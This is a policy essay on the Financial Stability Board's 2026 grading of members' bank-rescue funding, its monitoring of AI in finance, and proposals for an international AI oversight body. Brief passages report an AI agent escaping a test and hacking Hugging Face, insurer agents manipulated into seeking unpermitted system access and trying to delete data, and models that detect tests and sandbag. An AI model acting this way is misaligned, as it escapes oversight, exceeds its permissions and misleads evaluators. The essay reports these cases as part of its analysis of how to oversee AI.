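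In January 2026 the FSB reported that most jurisdictions had aligned their resolution regimes with the Key Attributes, although funding remained a weak point. Nine months later, a review of 19 jurisdictions found that four fully complied with the part on funding. This was probably the hardest part of the standard, and the FSB chose it because it expected problems, so the result does not show that compliance with the other 11 parts is as poor. Even so, the January report clearly implied more compliance than the reviewers found.

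### The 2026 report

The interim report promised recommendations on how the FSB could monitor its members better. The next report, *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review: 2026 report*, came out in mid-October 2026. According to the FSB's *Reports to the G20*, it covers how the FSB's policy development process can help improve implementation. The emphasis has therefore moved from how the FSB monitors members to how it writes recommendations.

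Some members told the FSB that its resolution standard was too inflexible for countries with publicly owned financial institutions, and others said the repo rules were not worth the cost in a small market. These objections are to the recommendations themselves, so more frequent monitoring would only have recorded them more often. If officials had worked through how a small market or a state-owned bank would apply the text before agreeing to it, they could have changed it or openly exempted some members.

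A record of implementation can improve because members do more of what they promised or because they promise less. Consensus in the Plenary already favours weaker texts, and if the FSB also judged its drafting by how many members carry out the result, it would have another reason to recommend what most of them already do. A well-drafted rule also has to work once everyone has adopted it, and the money market fund rules did not.

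The change of emphasis may also have to do with the G20 presidency. The interim report warned that the FSB's plans depend on each year's presidency, and the United States took over from South Africa in December 2025. The United States had put none of the last part of Basel III into force and had less reason than South Africa to want tougher monitoring. This is only a guess about motive, and the peer review published a few days earlier suggests that the FSB was not simply backing away from monitoring.

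### Public money for failing banks

A bank can run out of cash even after a bail-in has made it solvent again, because its customers may still withdraw their deposits. The bank can sell assets and borrow from the central bank against collateral. Once it has no acceptable collateral left, usually only the state can keep it open, by lending to it or guaranteeing loans from others.

The interim report noted that IMF and World Bank assessments had been finding gaps in such funding at several FSB members since 2018, but that the FSB had never comprehensively monitored this part of its standard. Four months later, in February 2026, the FSB published terms of reference for a peer review. The FSB's *Thematic Peer Review on Public Sector Backstop Funding Mechanisms* (2026) says the review aims to evaluate members' progress and their adherence to Key Attribute 6, which covers funding, and to guiding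 principles from 2016.

Better Regulation's *Funding of firms in resolution* (2024) summarises Key Attribute 6. Authorities should not have to rely on nationalising or bailing out a failing firm. If they lend to it temporarily, they should be able to recover any losses from its shareholders and unsecured creditors or, if necessary, from the rest of the financial industry. The reviewers sent members a questionnaire, and the FSB asked the public for comments by the end of March on how such mechanisms work, how they protect taxpayers and what difficulties had come up.

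The review appeared on 9 October 2026 and graded 19 jurisdictions, counting the EU's banking union as one. (The banking union is the group of EU countries, mainly those that use the euro, that share a bank supervisor and a fund for dealing with failed banks.) Colliander (2026), in *EU:s krisfond får underbetyg*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, reported these overall grades:

| Overall grade | Jurisdictions |
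|---|---|
| Compliant | Hong Kong, Japan, United Kingdom, United States |
| Materially non-compliant | Banking union, Brazil, China, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Türkiye |

The other nine jurisdictions fell short of full compliance as well. "Materially non-compliant" is the grade that the EU's capital rules received in 2014.

The reviewers also graded parts of each system, including whether the money is credibly available, whether the state can recover its losses, and whether the terms limit moral hazard, the tendency of banks to take more risks if they expect a rescue. Three jurisdictions with the same overall grade did quite differently on these:

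| | Banking union | China | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible funding | Marked down | Materially non-compliant | Failed |
| Recovery of public losses | Compliant | Largely compliant | Failed |
| Limits on moral hazard | Compliant | Materially non-compliant | Failed |

The reviewers thus gave funding more weight than the other questions in the banking union's case. That is reasonable, since even a well-designed fund would not save a bank if it ran out of money quickly. But a reader who saw only the overall grades would think the banking union and Türkiye had the same problem.

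### Why the banking union and China were marked down

The banking union's Single Resolution Fund held a little over €81 billion at the start of 2026. If a large bank failed and customers withdrew €120 billion more than it could cover by selling assets and borrowing from the European Central Bank, the fund would be about €39 billion short. It could try to borrow the rest, but it would be selling bonds without a credit rating, and only during a crisis. The reviewers wrote that they could not assume it would raise enough money in time.

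European governments had already agreed that the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund for governments, would lend the resolution fund up to €68 billion, enough to cover the shortfall in the example. But every euro-area country has to ratify the agreement, and Italy never has. In May 2026, with an Italian election approaching, the others gave up pressing Italy to ratify. The countries that did ratify now share a low grade that is at least partly due to Italy's refusal.

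The reviewers counted only mechanisms already in law, so the European Stability Mechanism's loan did not count. The same rule probably explains Switzerland's grade. The Swiss government showed in 2023 that it could provide the money within days, but a year later FSB reviewers were still asking for a permanent law. The rule can make a country look less prepared than it is, but it is still the right one. Giving credit for plans would encourage every government to produce one, and members' forecasts for Basel III and crypto-assets have often been wrong.

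Colliander notes that Nordea, a Finnish bank, has assets of €712 billion, almost nine times the size of the resolution fund that protects it. This comparison overstates the problem, because the fund would only have to cover withdrawals that the bank could not meet in other ways, after shareholders and creditors had taken losses. The large foreign-currency flows at some banks are more worrying. The reviewers raised this point but did not include it in the grades. About half of Nordea's liquidity buffer is in Nordic currencies other than the euro, such as the Swedish krona, which the European Central Bank can't print.

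China's problems are more practical. According to Caixin's *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制 多地获"重大不合规"评级* (2026), the reviewers found that neither the deposit insurance fund nor the newer financial stability fund had reached its target size. China's central bank is supposed to be able to lend to the deposit insurance fund, but the authorities had not finished the lending procedures.

### A new way of grading members

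The FSB had sorted jurisdictions into groups before. Its 2011 list of uncooperative countries relied on IMF and World Bank ratings, and its crypto reviewers placed governments at five stages but said these were not a judgement of compliance. The backstop review seems to be the first in which the FSB used the four compliance grades to rate its own members by name against a standard it wrote itself.

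It also kept the harsher label "materially non-compliant", which the Basel Committee had dropped the year before.

The officials involved did not protect their own countries. Soledad Núñez, deputy governor of the Bank of Spain, chaired the review and said that further work was urgently needed. Spain and Germany received a low grade through the banking union, and Saudi Arabia, whose central bank governor sat in Quarles's group, received the same grade.

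The grades have attracted the publicity that peer pressure depends on. Two days after publication, Caixin, one of China's best-known financial news outlets, reported that China's arrangements were well short of the international standard. Six weeks after publication, Risk.net published *Q&A* (Wood, 2026), an interview with the FSB's secretary general, John Schindler, which introduced the subject by reporting that China and the EU were among those with a "failing grade".

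It is too early to tell whether any government will change its rules as a result. If officials again fix what they control and leave the rest to legislators, as they did with the capital rules graded in 2014, China should improve first, because its authorities can pay more into the two funds and finish the lending procedures without waiting for another country. If China's grade has not changed in a few years, this explanation will look weaker. The banking union needs a vote in the Italian parliament, which has resisted pressure from its closest partners for years and is unlikely to change its position because of a table published in Basel.

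### Modernising the rules

On 14 October 2026, five days after publishing the grades, the FSB opened a consultation on principles for "regulatory and supervisory modernisation". In a short description, the FSB says that its members are reviewing their regulatory frameworks and that the principles should help keep those frameworks effective and efficient.

American agencies also used the word "modernise" in March for their proposals to lower capital requirements. The evidence that the FSB is helping its members to get out of old promises, even as it checks them more strictly, is weaker than the timing of the two documents suggests. A consultation does not change any standard, and after 17 years some rules are bound to duplicate one another or require data that nobody uses. Members were already reviewing their rules, and common principles might restrain a government that would otherwise simply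 cut them.

The evidence for stricter monitoring is stronger than the evidence that members' commitment has weakened across the board. Bailey told the G20 in October 2025 that the FSB was strengthening its monitoring and peer reviews, according to FindKnowDo's *FSB Chair Calls for Full Implementation of Global Financial Reforms*, and within a year the FSB had published the backstop grades. But those grades come from one review of one part of one standard. The clearest signs of weaker commitment concern Basel III, and include the American proposals and Bowman's remark about leaving the Committee, while the derivatives reforms and the requirements for loss-absorbing debt are still in force.

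The principles could make the reviewers' work harder, though. A government that gets a low grade for weakening a rule can reply that the FSB itself recommended efficiency, and "efficient" is at least as hard to assess as "comprehensive" was in the crypto framework. The FSB could prevent this by stating in the final version that members may simplify their rules in any way that still meets the agreed standards.

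## The Financial Stability Board's work on frontier AI

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) grades its members on reforms they agreed to after 2008. They have agreed to nothing on AI that a reviewer could grade, so the FSB has focused on monitoring vulnerabilities. It published its first report on AI in finance in 2017 and its second in November 2024. According to slides by Oezcan (2025), a member of the FSB secretariat, the second report's main findings were that the spread of AI was "not yet transformational", that existing rules covered many of the risks, and that authorities lacked data. The South African G20 presidency then asked the FSB how authorities could get that data.

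### What the FSB wanted authorities to measure

The FSB published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* in October 2025. It had surveyed its members early that year and received 28 replies, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected some data on how financial firms use AI, but far fewer could say what dangers this created.

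The FSB proposed several dozen indicators. Some are direct, such as the number of important services that would stop if one supplier failed, while others are proxies, such as job advertisements and patents. The largest American banks have filed over 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years, which shows their interest in AI but not whether their payments would stop if a supplier failed. The table gives an example for each of the four main vulnerabilities.

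| Vulnerability | One proposed indicator | Problem with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on a few suppliers | Critical AI services that depend on one provider | Firms mostly judge for themselves what is critical |
| Investors acting alike | Number of institutions using each popular model | Only proxies exist |
| Cyber attacks | AI-related attacks on the financial sector | Authorities mostly count all cyber incidents together |
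| Unreliable or badly governed models | Trends in supervisors' findings on firms' AI models | No specific indicator for misaligned systems, which depart from the rules or aims set for them |

### Reliance on the same models and chips

Few banks could afford to build a large language model, so most must use someone else's or go without. The FSB describes chips as the most concentrated layer of the supply chain, followed by cloud computing, which a few global companies dominate. The market for models also tends towards concentration.

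Suppose three banks buy fraud-detection software from three different companies, all of which use the same developer's model on the same cloud service. Each bank can truthfully tell its supervisor that it has its own supplier, but an outage at the cloud company would stop the fraud checks at all three. As with the money market funds in 2008, an examiner who looked at one firm at a time would miss the link.

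The best figures in the report come from surveys by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. In 2024 outside suppliers provided 33% of British financial firms' uses of AI, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common model providers accounted for 44% of all the model providers firms named, up from 18%. Firms rated only about 16% of these outside-supplied uses as highly important to their business, so an outage in 2024 would probably have been disruptive but not a crisis. But these are the firms' own ratings, and the FSB expected use to grow.

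Relying on the same models could also make investors behave alike. If many funds ask one model how to respond to bad news, they may all sell the same bonds at once. The FSB found little evidence that this was happening yet. But it cited a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who linked trading volumes and price swings to ChatGPT outages, which suggests that a noticeable number of investors were using it.

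The FSB saw open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, as a way to reduce dependence on particular suppliers. They do reduce it, but they don't stop institutions from behaving similarly, because those that download the same model share its mistakes. Open-weight models may also be harder to track, because a bank often has no contract with the developer of a model it has downloaded, and a register compiled from supplier contracts could leave that model out.

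### The data it could not get

Fewer than half of the authorities that replied collected data every year, and none did so more often. Most of the surveys and reports they relied on were voluntary, so the firms that answered may not have been typical. The authorities also defined AI differently, and some had no definition.

Firms also differ in how they classify a model they have bought and modified. Some count it as an outside product, while others count it as their own. Suppose two banks each have six AI applications, all adapted from the same developer's model. If one bank reports six outside applications and the other reports none, the supervisor records six applications that depend on outsiders, when the true figure is twelve.

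The most serious gap is in oversight of AI suppliers. Authorities told the FSB that they had difficulty monitoring these companies, which fall outside financial regulation, and their surveys generally did not include them. The FSB suggested that authorities engage with AI firms "where appropriate", which leaves the firms free to decline.

Nearly all of this effort went into how financial firms use AI, which was a reasonable priority in 2025. But a bank that uses no AI can still be attacked by someone who does, and it would have nothing to enter in a register of AI services. The proposed count of AI-related attacks would cover the bank only after an attack, and only if someone could tell that AI had been involved.

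### Mythos and the letter of August 2026

In April 2026 the FSB gathered information from its members about Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, and the danger of its use in cyber attacks. The exercise suited the FSB because some members knew much more about the model than others. According to Seers, a Reuters reporter, the US administration tightly controlled the model's release and at one point restricted it to US nationals. Authorities in other countries would have struggled to learn much about Mythos directly, but they could ask other members through the FSB.

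Little of what the members shared has become public, and the FSB's publications from early May to mid-October include no report on the exercise. The law firm Linklaters, in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, connects concern about Mythos with the FSB's next step on AI, a consultation in June. The exercise may also have shaped the letter that the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, sent to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August and published three days later. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* points out that his previous two letters had concentrated on matters such as private credit and the conflict in the Middle East.

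Bailey put cyber risk first among the dangers of frontier AI. He thought these models could change the speed, scale and economics of attacks. A model that quickly finds software flaws gives banks less time to repair them, and a hurried repair can break something. An attack on a technology company that many banks use could also damage confidence across the financial system. Seers recalls that in July an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

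The letter advised financial firms to fix weaknesses faster and be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). This means starting again with blank machines and clean copies of the data, in case attackers have left something behind in the old systems.

His advice to governments went beyond finance. The National (2026) quotes him as writing that many jurisdictions lack protocols "to manage the development, release and deployment" of advanced frontier models. He asked them to prioritise safe and responsible release and to support it worldwide. The trade publication PYMNTS, in *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*, interpreted this as a call for financial regulators to push safety controls upstream from the banks that use models to the companies that develop them. That is a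 fair summary of the aim, but financial regulators mostly lack the means to achieve it. The FSB (2026) said the request was directed at jurisdictions, and added that it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

Bailey also raised a risk that financial authorities already know how to look for in any industry. AI companies and the large cloud providers increasingly invest in one another, and investors have been buying technology shares with borrowed money. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on renting the cloud company's computers. The money comes back as sales, and both companies look healthier. If investors then lose faith in the developer, the cloud company loses a customer and much of its investment, and funds that borrowed to buy its shares may have to sell.

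A month later Bailey called for an AI kill switch, a way to shut a system down in an emergency, without waiting for regulation. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) also reports a warning from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee that AI was making risks to financial stability worse and more intertwined. A bank supervisor could require banks to be able to turn off the AI systems they run, but it could not require the same of developers.

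### Twelve practices for financial firms

Bailey's October letter to the G20 introduced several reports, including the final version of the FSB's sound practices for adopting AI. According to the summary that Basar reproduces, the FSB expects the safe adoption of AI across the financial system to remain an important part of its agenda next year. In August Bailey had asked governments to act on the release of models. Banks adopt models after release, and the FSB's members can supervise that adoption.

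The FSB published the 12 practices on 15 October. Four concern how the whole firm is run, including its senior managers' duties, and eight cover an AI system from selection to daily use. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the practices, including assessing the risks of each application before and during its use, keeping human supervision in proportion to a system's autonomy, and planning for trouble at outside suppliers.

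One case study shows why the advice on supervision matters. During testing, a large life insurer found that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found these problems before they affected customers, and the practices should make such early detection more common.

The practices are voluntary and firms can adapt them to their size. The FSB wrote in the June draft that it did not intend to set an international standard. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the FSB did not develop the practices to address the risks of frontier models, although some would help firms respond. The final version has more on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers, but it is still advice for firms that adopt AI. A bank could follow all 12 practices without making a developer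 any less likely to release a dangerous model.

The FSB moved quickly. It published the draft on 10 June, closed the consultation on 22 July and finished in October. FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) reports that Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, who led the work, said at the launch that frontier AI showed how fast the technology was changing. The FSB could move this fast partly because the practices do not require governments to do anything, such as change a law. A peer review would therefore have no implementation gap to find.

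### Where the members' authority ends

The FSB's members are financial authorities, with power over banks but not over AI developers. A banking supervisor can ask a bank which AI models it uses and what it would do if one stopped working. It can make the bank test its recovery plans and tell it to drop a supplier that it cannot manage safely. But the supervisor normally cannot require a developer to say whether it tested a new model for dangerous hacking skills. It has to rely on the developer to answer voluntarily, or ask another part of government, which may not know either.

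This limit is tighter than the one in Switzerland, where reviewers depended on FINMA, but FINMA could inspect Credit Suisse. If the FSB sent members a questionnaire about safety at frontier developers, most of the officials who received it would have no inspection reports to draw on.

### Could the FSB monitor AI more widely?

The best argument for giving the FSB a wider role is that its members already meet. The United States, China, the EU and the UK all have seats in its Plenary, and a new body might need years to bring them together. The FSB also has procedures for surveys and peer reviews, and regional groups through which it can consult non-members. Its exercise on Mythos shows that members will use it to exchange information about a particular model.

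The FSB's charter also lets it write standards for gaps that no other body covers. Bailey's letter comes close to describing such a gap, since a model that makes cyber attacks cheap could harm banks everywhere and many governments have no protocol for its release. The FSB could reasonably argue that its charter allows it to recommend what a release protocol should contain, at least regarding attacks on banks.

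That argument does not extend to frontier AI in general. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would also threaten the financial system, but the effect on banks would not be the main concern. A financial stability body would have little reason to examine that risk and few people able to do so. The FSB borrows most of its small staff from financial authorities, and its members already struggle to establish which models their own banks use.

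The FSB's most important members could send AI officials to Basel alongside their bankers. This would bring in some of the missing expertise, but the FSB would then be hosting a new body with different people and a different purpose. The AI officials would still lack powers that few of their governments have created, and the FSB's name and procedures would not supply them.

On balance, the FSB is a poor host for general monitoring, but it could do more within finance than it has so far. A thematic peer review could check whether each member can name the model and cloud providers that its largest banks' critical services depend on. Members would have to get most of this information from banks, which they can compel to answer, and the results could go in a table with one row per jurisdiction. The October 2025 report already supplies the indicators but sets no date by which members have to use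 them.

The FSB cannot itself fulfil Bailey's other request, for protocols on the release of models. He addressed it to finance ministers and central bank governors, so its effect depends on whether they can persuade the colleagues at home who are responsible for AI.

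## Proposals for an AI counterpart, tested against the record

Since 2023, researchers, company executives and officials have proposed various bodies to monitor frontier AI. Several take the FSB, the Basel Committee or FATF as a model. The proposal that borrows most openly from the FSB would give the new body far more power than the FSB has.

### A Geotechnology Stability Board

The best-known proposal, *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023), calls for "technoprudential" policy. The analogy is with the FSB and the IMF, which try to limit risks to the financial system without holding back growth. Ian Bremmer heads the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, was running the AI company Inflection at the time, and now runs Microsoft's AI business.

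Their plan has three parts. A scientific panel would establish the facts about AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The United States and China would try to slow the spread of the most dangerous systems, perhaps with a third party monitoring advanced chips and data centres. A Geotechnology Stability Board would prevent or respond to crises. It would have the support of national regulators and international standard-setters, and would deal directly with the largest technology companies, which Bremmer and Suleyman compare to systemically important banks.

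Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted this board to have "clear authority" over open-weight models, so that it could take down an extremely dangerous one or direct national authorities to do so. The FSB cannot order anyone to do anything, and its strongest measure against a member is a critical statement on its website. Bremmer and Suleyman would have companies sign the agreements alongside governments, which would keep the final veto, whereas banks have no seat at the FSB.

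Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) wanted these powers because they think AI safety depends on the worst-governed country or company. In *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, they warn that a single defection could let a dangerous model escape, so joining should be easy and leaving hard. This counts against their choice of the FSB as a model, because its members can leave whenever they like, and only nine of 19 jurisdictions have the whole last part of Basel III in force. Finance has coped with those gaps, but if one gap in AI rules could be disastrous, a body built like the FSB would be the wrong choice.

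The argument is probably too strong for training the most capable models, which takes data centres that few countries have. It is more convincing for open-weight models, because anyone can copy them after release.

### From self-reporting to inspections

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four possible institutions. One would build scientific consensus, another would spread access to AI, and a third would carry out safety research. The fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Its precedents include FATF and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards for air travel.

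Ho and colleagues rank forms of monitoring by how intrusive they are. In the least intrusive, countries report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In between, FATF and ICAO check that a country has adopted good rules and sometimes that it enforces them. In the most intrusive, inspectors would look for large data centres and visit them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. It is harder to get governments to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

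Most FSB monitoring is stricter than self-reporting but milder than FATF's. The FSB's experience with crypto rules and bank-rescue funding suggests that an AI body should not rely on self-reporting for long, because members reported more progress than reviewers later found.

Ho and colleagues also suggest that members could encourage countries to join by making access to advanced AI or computing power conditional on taking part. Members could also refuse to import AI from countries without a certificate, as governments can close their airspace to airlines from countries that fall short of ICAO's standards. The FSB has never had an incentive like that. But an import ban works best against a country whose AI others can do without, and most countries could not easily give up American models.

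*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes a similar but narrower proposal, that governments could coordinate cloud companies' checks on their customers through a body like FATF, without a formal treaty.

### Capital buffers for AI companies

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) is the most detailed recent proposal to copy bank regulation. It concerns models that developers use inside their own companies, which are often more capable than the ones they sell and which few laws cover. Developers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse and calculate three figures for each model.

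One of these, "effective compute-at-risk", estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. The developer multiplies the computing power used to train the model by its autonomy and its reach, each scored from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of computing power, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5 scores 40.

Another figure counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model to find faults, giving more weight to testers who are independent or have better access. Mehta's illustrative weights count an hour with full access to the model's internals as 1 and an hour with only the ordinary customer interface as 0.2. If the testers are equally independent, 5,000 hours through the customer interface count the same as 1,000 hours with full access. The last figure measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack. A developer with a risky or poorly tested model would have to accept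 a larger "buffer", meaning more audits, tighter access or slower deployment.

One weakness of the first figure is that it measures autonomy and reach relative to the leading systems at the time. If a competitor releases a more autonomous model, an existing model's autonomy might fall from 0.8 to 0.6 and its score from 40 to 30, although its abilities have not changed. Mehta considers the relative scale an advantage because it moves with the industry, but if every developer's models became more autonomous together, that part of the score would not rise. Mehta also proposes a separate index of how fast the whole industry is advancing. It combines the growth of these scores across the leading developers with results from dangerous-capability tests and benchmarks for AI agents, so it could capture some of what the scores miss.

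Mehta also proposes a public "AI-Basel dashboard" showing each country's progress, and thinks that agreement between the United States, the EU and one other large jurisdiction would do a lot to stop companies from seeking out countries with weak rules. The dashboard is the part of the plan with the longest record in finance. The Basel Committee has had one for years, and the United States and the EU are among the members with the most important gaps.

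Mehta acknowledges other limits of the comparison. AI capability has no balance sheet for an auditor to check, and no market continually reprices a developer's risk. If safeguards fail, no institution can step in the way a central bank can lend to stop a panic.

### Treaties, inspectors and private referees

Other writers think a body without legal force would be too weak. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that FATF and ICAO, unlike the IAEA, have no non-proliferation treaty behind them. It proposes an inspectorate for AI backed by an agreement on chips. It answers the objection that governments disagree about the danger by arguing that the main powers agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also favours binding obligations with inspections, like those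 in the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

AI inspectors would have to check that a country has declared everything it should, which financial reviewers seldom attempt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adopts the IAEA's distinction between checking that a country's declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. If a government declares three large data centres, inspectors can visit them to confirm how they are being used, but they must also satisfy themselves that there isn't a fourth. FSB reviewers work mainly from questionnaires and published law, which reveal little about what a member has left out, though this matters less in banking because it is hard to run a big bank in secret.

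The delays to Basel III support the critics, because publicity did not make the largest members adopt rules they had agreed to. But a government that won't apply a bank rule nine years after agreeing to it may not welcome foreign inspectors in its most valuable companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that inspectorates struggle to enforce agreements when relations between states are bad. The main counterargument is that states have sometimes accepted intrusive checks when they feared a rival more than they disliked inspection. Washington and Moscow let each other's officials count their missiles, which neither would have done just to ensure fair competition.

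This is partly why some people would start with the United States and China. Bremmer and Suleyman made a deal between the two countries the second part of their plan. Others want something broader. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, puts the UN at the centre and records China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to agree by next year on a framework with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

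Finance also offers a rival template in FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants an American-led body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry down. Brookings, a Washington think tank, wanted the G7 to accept AI executives' offer to set common standards, but only if governments and civil society took part and someone could enforce the results.

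*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further in the same direction. It argues that international governance is poorly suited to the transition to advanced AI and proposes letting developers opt into oversight by private bodies.

A FINRA for AI would complement an FSB for AI. The FSB depends on national supervisors who can inspect firms, and the United States has no such supervisor for AI developers. If Congress created one, foreign officials could review its work.

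### What others already do

A new body would not start from nothing. By late 2026 several organisations were doing parts of the job:

| Part of the job | Who does it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | National AI safety and security institutes, which also test together | Most cannot compel a developer to take part |
| Assessing the science | A UN panel of 40 experts | Does not review governments |
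| Company reporting | The OECD, which publishes developers' answers about how they manage risk | Voluntary, and nobody checks the answers |
| Binding duties | The EU's AI Act | Mostly reaches models that companies sell in the EU |
| Talks between the two leading countries | A US–China dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Only two governments |
| Observing developers from inside | Outside evaluators placed in companies | The companies set the terms |

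The EU's law is the strongest of these. As Mehta describes it, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers that don't.

The US–China channel could be the most useful in an emergency because it might let one government quickly warn the other about a dangerous model, but it gives third countries no information. Axios reported the channel after a summit between the two countries (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026).

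Evaluators working inside AI companies come closest to bank supervision. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (October 2026) said that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic can ask for narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Unlike banks, which cannot send their examiners away, these companies could stop granting access.

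Peer review would check whether governments have kept their promises about frontier AI and publish the results, which none of these arrangements does. But so far governments have promised little that is definite enough to check.

### What financial reviewers could take for granted

Officials who review one another's bank rules start with several advantages that an AI body would have only in part or not at all.

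The advantage of financial peer review that is hardest to reproduce for AI is a standard that assessors can measure, such as the capital ratio. AI tests are less reliable, and Mehta cites evidence that some models recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Banks also make their balance sheets look better before reporting dates, but this usually shows in the accounts. An AI body could begin with procedures, which are easier to check. The Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* describes a think tank's July 2026 proposal for testing before deployment and incident reports within 72 hours. An assessor can check whether a country's law includes the 72-hour deadline.

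Reviewers who graded particular models would also always be late. A Basel assessment takes about a year, and Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Reviewers could instead ask whether a government has an authority that can see test results and stop a release. Such powers change slowly enough to review every few years, though the technical tests behind them would need updating much more often.

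Those powers exist in some places. The EU has its AI Act, and the World Internet Conference report describes Chinese rules that require safety assessments and labels on AI-generated content. Mehta points out that neither of the American agencies best placed to collect incident reports can require developers to send them.

The United States has relied on agreements with companies. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that six companies have promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January. A reviewer could check whether the companies kept their promises, but it is unclear what the government could do if one did not.

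Peer review also needs competent peers who are free to be frank. Britain, the EU and the United States all have staff who can test models, but most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and neither government would want the other's reviewers learning how its country's models work. A team from, say, Britain, Japan and Singapore could review both governments if it examined legal powers and asked for no technical secrets. Bank reviewers already work much like this, since they never see individual loans.

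The FSB's members also shared a crisis, and they best carried out the reforms they agreed on soon after it. AI has caused alarm but no comparable loss. Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026) reports that more than 100 experts want independent oversight of the leading AI companies. The same month, *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the campaigning Future of Life Institute's response to speeches at the UN, welcomed the leaders' calls for coordination but asked for practical solutions. Members of a body set up before a crisis may be slow to act, but the body could still prepare and test rules for when they want them. The G20 had no such rules ready in 2008.

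The need for access to foreign markets puts pressure on AI developers as well as banks. A bank needs a licence in each country where it takes deposits, so its home government has a reason to satisfy foreign supervisors. An AI developer can sell over the internet without opening a foreign office, but it still wants European and Asian customers, and the EU applies its AI Act to foreign developers who sell there. This pressure does not reach models that a company uses only internally or open-weight models already downloaded.

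### How the list of important banks is made

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) updates its list of global systemically important banks every November, and the 2026 list is already out. According to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), each bank's score is based on 13 indicators that the Basel Committee publishes for a large sample of banks.

The indicators fall into five equally weighted categories: size, links with other financial firms, services that would be hard to replace (such as payments), complexity, and cross-border activity. For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's figure by the sample total. A bank with shares of 3%, 2.5%, 4%, 2% and 1.5% in the five categories would have an average of 2.6%, or 260 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The cut-off for the list is 130, but national supervisors can argue for adding a bank below it.

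The score then puts each listed bank in a "bucket". A score of 260 falls in the second, which requires extra capital of 1.5% of risk-weighted assets, or €15 billion for a bank with €1 trillion of such assets. S&P Global (2025) reports that in 2025 the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up to the third bucket, which requires 2%, and Deutsche Bank dropped from the second to the first, which requires 1%.

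Members agreed on the formula once, and it now determines most of each year's result, so a government whose bank moves up has little to negotiate about.

The formula also measures only how much each bank matters relative to the others. Since the scores are shares of a total, they don't change if every bank doubles its derivatives business, so other tools have to track whether the whole system is becoming more dangerous.

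### A list of AI developers

Mehta proposes a similar tier for AI companies whose failure or compromise would have serious effects on others. The five banking categories translate fairly naturally:

| Category for banks | Possible counterpart for AI developers | Who has the data now |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Computing power used to train and run models | Developers and cloud companies |
| Links with other firms | Shared models, chips and cloud suppliers | Financial supervisors, partly and only for finance |
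| Services hard to replace | Critical services that would stop if the model did | Mostly the customers |
| Complexity | Autonomy of AI agents and the tools they can use | Developers |
| Cross-border activity | Customers and users abroad | Developers |

Choosing the companies would be easier than getting their figures. There are only a handful of leading developers, so each would have a large share of most indicators, and few people would dispute the names. But developers treat much of the information needed as a trade secret, whereas banks must give their figures to supervisors and publish many of them.

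A list like this would miss some of the danger, because the bank formula measures how much damage a firm's failure would do to others. A bank with a tiny score can fail without much effect abroad, but a small developer with few customers could do a great deal of damage without failing, for example by releasing an open-weight model that finds software flaws. The list would therefore also need to include any company whose model passed an agreed threshold for dangerous capabilities, whatever its size. The EU already does something similar by presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate others.

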